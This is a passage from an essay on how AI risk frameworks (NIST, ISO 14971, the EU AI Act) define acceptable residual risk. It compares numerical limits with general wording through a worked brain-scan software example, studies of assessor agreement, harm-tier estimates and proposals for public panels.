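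That figure is the share that NIST misses of the security concerns these researchers found, not of all AI risks. They also judged the probability and severity of each concern themselves, on scales of one to five and one to four, so the two decimal places suggest far more precision than the method allows. They dropped any concern on which they couldn't agree, which makes the list look more settled than the subject is. The agreement they report for the NIST audit, 0.88 where 1 is perfect, measures how consistently they spotted concerns, not whether they would have rated them alike. The researchers acknowledge that the British and EU documents were never meant to be security standards, but say many organisations use them that way.

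The audit is useful as a list of passages to rewrite, but it can't show how often vague passages lead an organisation to accept too much risk.

### Would two assessors agree?

If the wording is too vague, different people should reach different verdicts on the same system. The closest tests cover only parts of that judgement. For *Farsight* (2024), seven raters assessed 895 possible harms from AI applications, with three raters for each harm. They marked on a four-point scale how far they agreed that a harm was likely, and that it was severe. *Farsight* measured the raters' agreement using kappa, a statistic that is 0 if raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. Kappa averaged 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, so on both parts of the usual definition of risk, the raters agreed only slightly more often than chance would produce.

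A detailed rubric seems to help a lot. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people assessed security threats to a system that lets AI agents make payments. They practised on two examples, then answered 21 narrow questions about each threat, and the researchers derived a severity level from their answers. The derived level matched an earlier rater's in 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%).

The two assessors in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) also had a rubric, but agreed less often. They scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3 and gave identical scores in 18 of 30 cases. In 11 of the other 12, their scores differed by one level. They disagreed mostly about controls that were described in a document but had no separate evidence. In the hospital example, the manual might describe a second reader who isn't listed on the night rota.

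Some types of requirement are also harder to classify than others. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 requirements of the EU AI Act. They agreed most about documentation duties and least about sources of risk specific to AI, which take more expert judgement. They classed all 18 requirements in Article 9 as process requirements.

These studies suggest that narrower questions produce more consistent answers, although the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. Consistent answers can still be wrong, since eight people using the same flawed rubric may all make the same mistake. None of the raters had to decide whether a remaining risk was acceptable. A researcher could cheaply test whether assessors agree on that by giving twenty of them the hospital's file and one framework's wording, then counting how many would approve the software.

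### Four injuries under four wordings

With the second reader in place, missed bleeds still seriously harm four people for every 100,000 scans the hospital's software processes. The table shows what someone could conclude from that figure under each of four acceptance rules. The numerical limit in the table is invented.

| Rule | Verdict on the four injuries | What follows if the risk fails |
|---|---|---|
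| NIST: the risk does not exceed the organisation's tolerance | None until the hospital sets a tolerance. They pass at five and fail at three | The hospital stops using the software or never starts |
| ISO 14971: the risk meets the maker's criteria, or the benefits outweigh it | None until the company sets criteria. At three they fail, but sparing 30 people may justify them | The company adds controls, narrows the intended use or abandons the product |
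| Article 9: the risk "is judged to be acceptable" | None. The provider judges, and an authority may disagree | The provider can't lawfully sell the software |
| Number: at most five serious injuries per 100,000 scans | They pass | Nothing, unless the rule also states an action |

Only the numerical rule determines whether a risk is acceptable without a further decision by the hospital or the company. The other three attach consequences to a risk that fails, but they don't set the limit. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for managing high-risk AI, makes the same point about NIST. Undefined words matter less than critics suggest, because once the hospital has set its tolerance at five, nobody needs to argue about what "tolerance" means.

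A numerical limit also has to specify the unit and the evidence that counts. The nuclear limits showed that the same four injuries can look tolerable per patient scanned and intolerable per patient with a bleed. The choice of evidence matters too. Suppose an inspector counts one year's injuries against a limit of five. If injuries occur independently, a hospital with a true average of four a year will record six or more, and fail, in about one year in five. A hospital with a true average of eight will record five or fewer, and pass, about as often. If the inspector counted over five years instead, with a limit of 25, only about 1% of hospitals averaging eight would pass, but each of the hospitals averaging eight would have seriously harmed about 40 people by then.

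### The case for general wording

A fixed numerical limit can become dangerously lenient as products improve. Suppose a standard allowed software to miss 8% of bleeds at a time when no product did better. If rival products now miss 2%, software that misses 8% is poor by comparison, but its maker can still point to a certificate. A duty to take account of the state of the art gets stricter as products improve, without needing amendment, though Fraser and Bello y Villarino worry about who would define the state of the art. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) gives the same reason for NIST's approach, which specifies outcomes but not methods so that the framework stays useful as technology changes.

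General wording also leaves value judgments to people who know the situation. A committee that set one acceptable miss rate for every hospital would either take useful software away from hospitals with no radiologist at night or let well-staffed hospitals be careless. If each hospital's board makes the choice, patients know whom to blame.

British safety law shows that abstract wording can last, since inspectors now apply a test from a coal-mining case to nuclear plants. But they can draw on decades of judgments and recognised good practice. Schnitzer and colleagues describe a similar difference within EU law, where the rules for classifying medical devices build on decades of experience, while the AI Act's classification rules have little precedent.

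Legislatures can also give general wording legal force. Colorado's original AI Act recognised the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a company's legal defence, although the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

Whether this defence succeeds for AI depends on who fills in the details. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI covers 12 areas of risk and suggests more than 200 actions, so it gives staff concrete things to do. But a list of actions doesn't set an acceptable level of residual risk, and the draft European standard on AI risk management leaves that level to the provider. As *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* explains, the EU's legislators assessed risk in the abstract when they sorted uses into tiers. Providers and deployers still have to assess and quantify the risks of actual systems.

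It is sensible for a general law to rely on specific standards, but for most AI systems the standards don't set a specific limit on residual risk either, so the company that wants to sell the product decides. Leaving that decision to accountable people works only if outsiders can see what they chose. If a board records its residual risk as "acceptable" without giving a figure or reason, patients can't hold it to account for that judgment.

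### The case against numbers

Numbers are easier to compare and add up than words, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that they can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk. A developer might multiply guesses to put the yearly risk of an AI-assisted epidemic at 0.03%. That figure looks as reliable as the brain-scan software's 8% miss rate, which comes from counting scans.

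People also game numerical limits. The brain-scan company could meet a limit on missed bleeds by making its software flag twice as many scans, but more healthy people would then have needless tests and operations. A hospital could meet a limit on serious injuries by recording some of them as moderate.

Rights violations, which a provider can't trade against benefits, are also hard to rate even on a rough scale, and trying to do so can cause harm. If a regulator allowed each hiring program 50 unlawful rejections a year, employers would soon treat those 50 as permitted.

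These are good reasons not to use numbers for everything, but much weaker reasons for setting no limit on missed bleeds. Hospitals can count those injuries, and a second limit on false alarms would make the first one harder to game. Companies can game words too, for instance by finding a reading of a legal definition that puts their product in a tier with lighter requirements. Vague words also hide uncertainty as well as false precision does. Anthropic's "very unlikely", for example, could fairly describe probabilities a hundred times apart. An outsider with good data can show that a number is wrong, which is much harder to do with the word "acceptable".

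### Proposed remedies

Some researchers want developers to sort estimated harm into tiers, each with its own safeguards, instead of relying on capability thresholds alone. They choose a scenario, break it into steps, and estimate each step with and without AI. Researchers have built nine such models of cyber risk, according to Ziosi and colleagues. In a simple invented version, 100 criminal groups each attempt 20 ransomware attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000:

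100 × 20 × 5% × $200,000 = $20 million

If an AI model lets each group attempt 30 attacks and raises the success rate to 6%, the total becomes $36 million, so the model adds $16 million of harm a year. A developer with a tier running from $10 million to $100 million would then know which safeguards it needs. Stelling and colleagues would also have the developer set a measurable test for those safeguards, such as that no more than 1% of attempts to get round them succeed. No company in their study scored above 10% for setting such a test.

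Tiers link an estimate to an action, but someone still has to choose the boundaries and defend the estimate. If the model raised the success rate to 25%, it would add $130 million and belong in the next tier. A developer with little data could often find a reasonable-looking estimate that puts the model in the tier the developer prefers.

Sector profiles could settle what to measure. A radiology profile might have companies count serious injuries per 100 patients with a bleed, report the rate separately for each age group, and compare it with the rate for radiologists working alone. Different companies' figures would then be comparable. The profile could also propose a limit, but if the profile was voluntary, as NIST's are, only a regulator or a customer could make a company comply with the limit.

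Ziosi and colleagues also cite proposals for the public to help set acceptance criteria, for example through panels of people with different interests. This would be a big change for frontier developers, nearly all of which scored 0% for seeking outside guidance on their risk tolerance. A panel of patients, radiologists and taxpayers could decide whether four serious injuries are acceptable if 30 are prevented, a question on which software engineers have no special authority.

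A panel's answer might depend on how the question is worded, since "one in 250 people with a bleed" sounds far more alarming than "one in 25,000 scans". The panel also can't make unlawful discrimination acceptable by voting for it, and any limit it sets has no effect unless somebody enforces it.

*Acceptable Misalignment* proposes conditions for "acceptable" risk from robots that keep learning after they go into use, which means their designers can't foresee everything they will do. Under this proposal, people should accept the remaining risk only if it is limited, they can publicly justify accepting it, and they can revise the decision later.

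Whether a risk is limited depends on its probability and severity, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, whether the harm is reversible, and whether small risks could add up. The justification has to cover who bears the risk, who had the power to accept it, and whether victims can get redress. Decisions must stay open to revision because circumstances change. For example, hotter weather can make playground equipment hot enough to burn children.

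For each setting, a group of specialists and other interested people would judge the risk acceptable, unacceptable, or acceptable only after certain changes. Robots would be used in organisations such as museums and hospitals before private homes, so that people could correct or withdraw them while staff were still watching them.

This test would catch problems with the brain-scan software that a limit of five injuries would miss. If patients under 40 with a bleed face nine times the risk of older ones, or an injured patient can't find out that software read her scan, the company will struggle to justify the four injuries even though they are within the limit. A hospital that had dismissed its night radiologists might also fail the test, because it could no longer easily reverse its decision.

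But the proposal relies on general words too. Developers have to reduce risk "as far as reasonably possible", and the limits on harm must be "credible". It also holds that a low probability doesn't make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable. Read strictly, that would rule out the brain-scan software, since a missed bleed can cause permanent brain damage, and it would also ground every airliner. On a milder reading, a low probability is not enough by itself, and the group has to work out what else is needed. *Acceptable Misalignment* leaves open who would oversee the process and whether it would suit systems built on language models.
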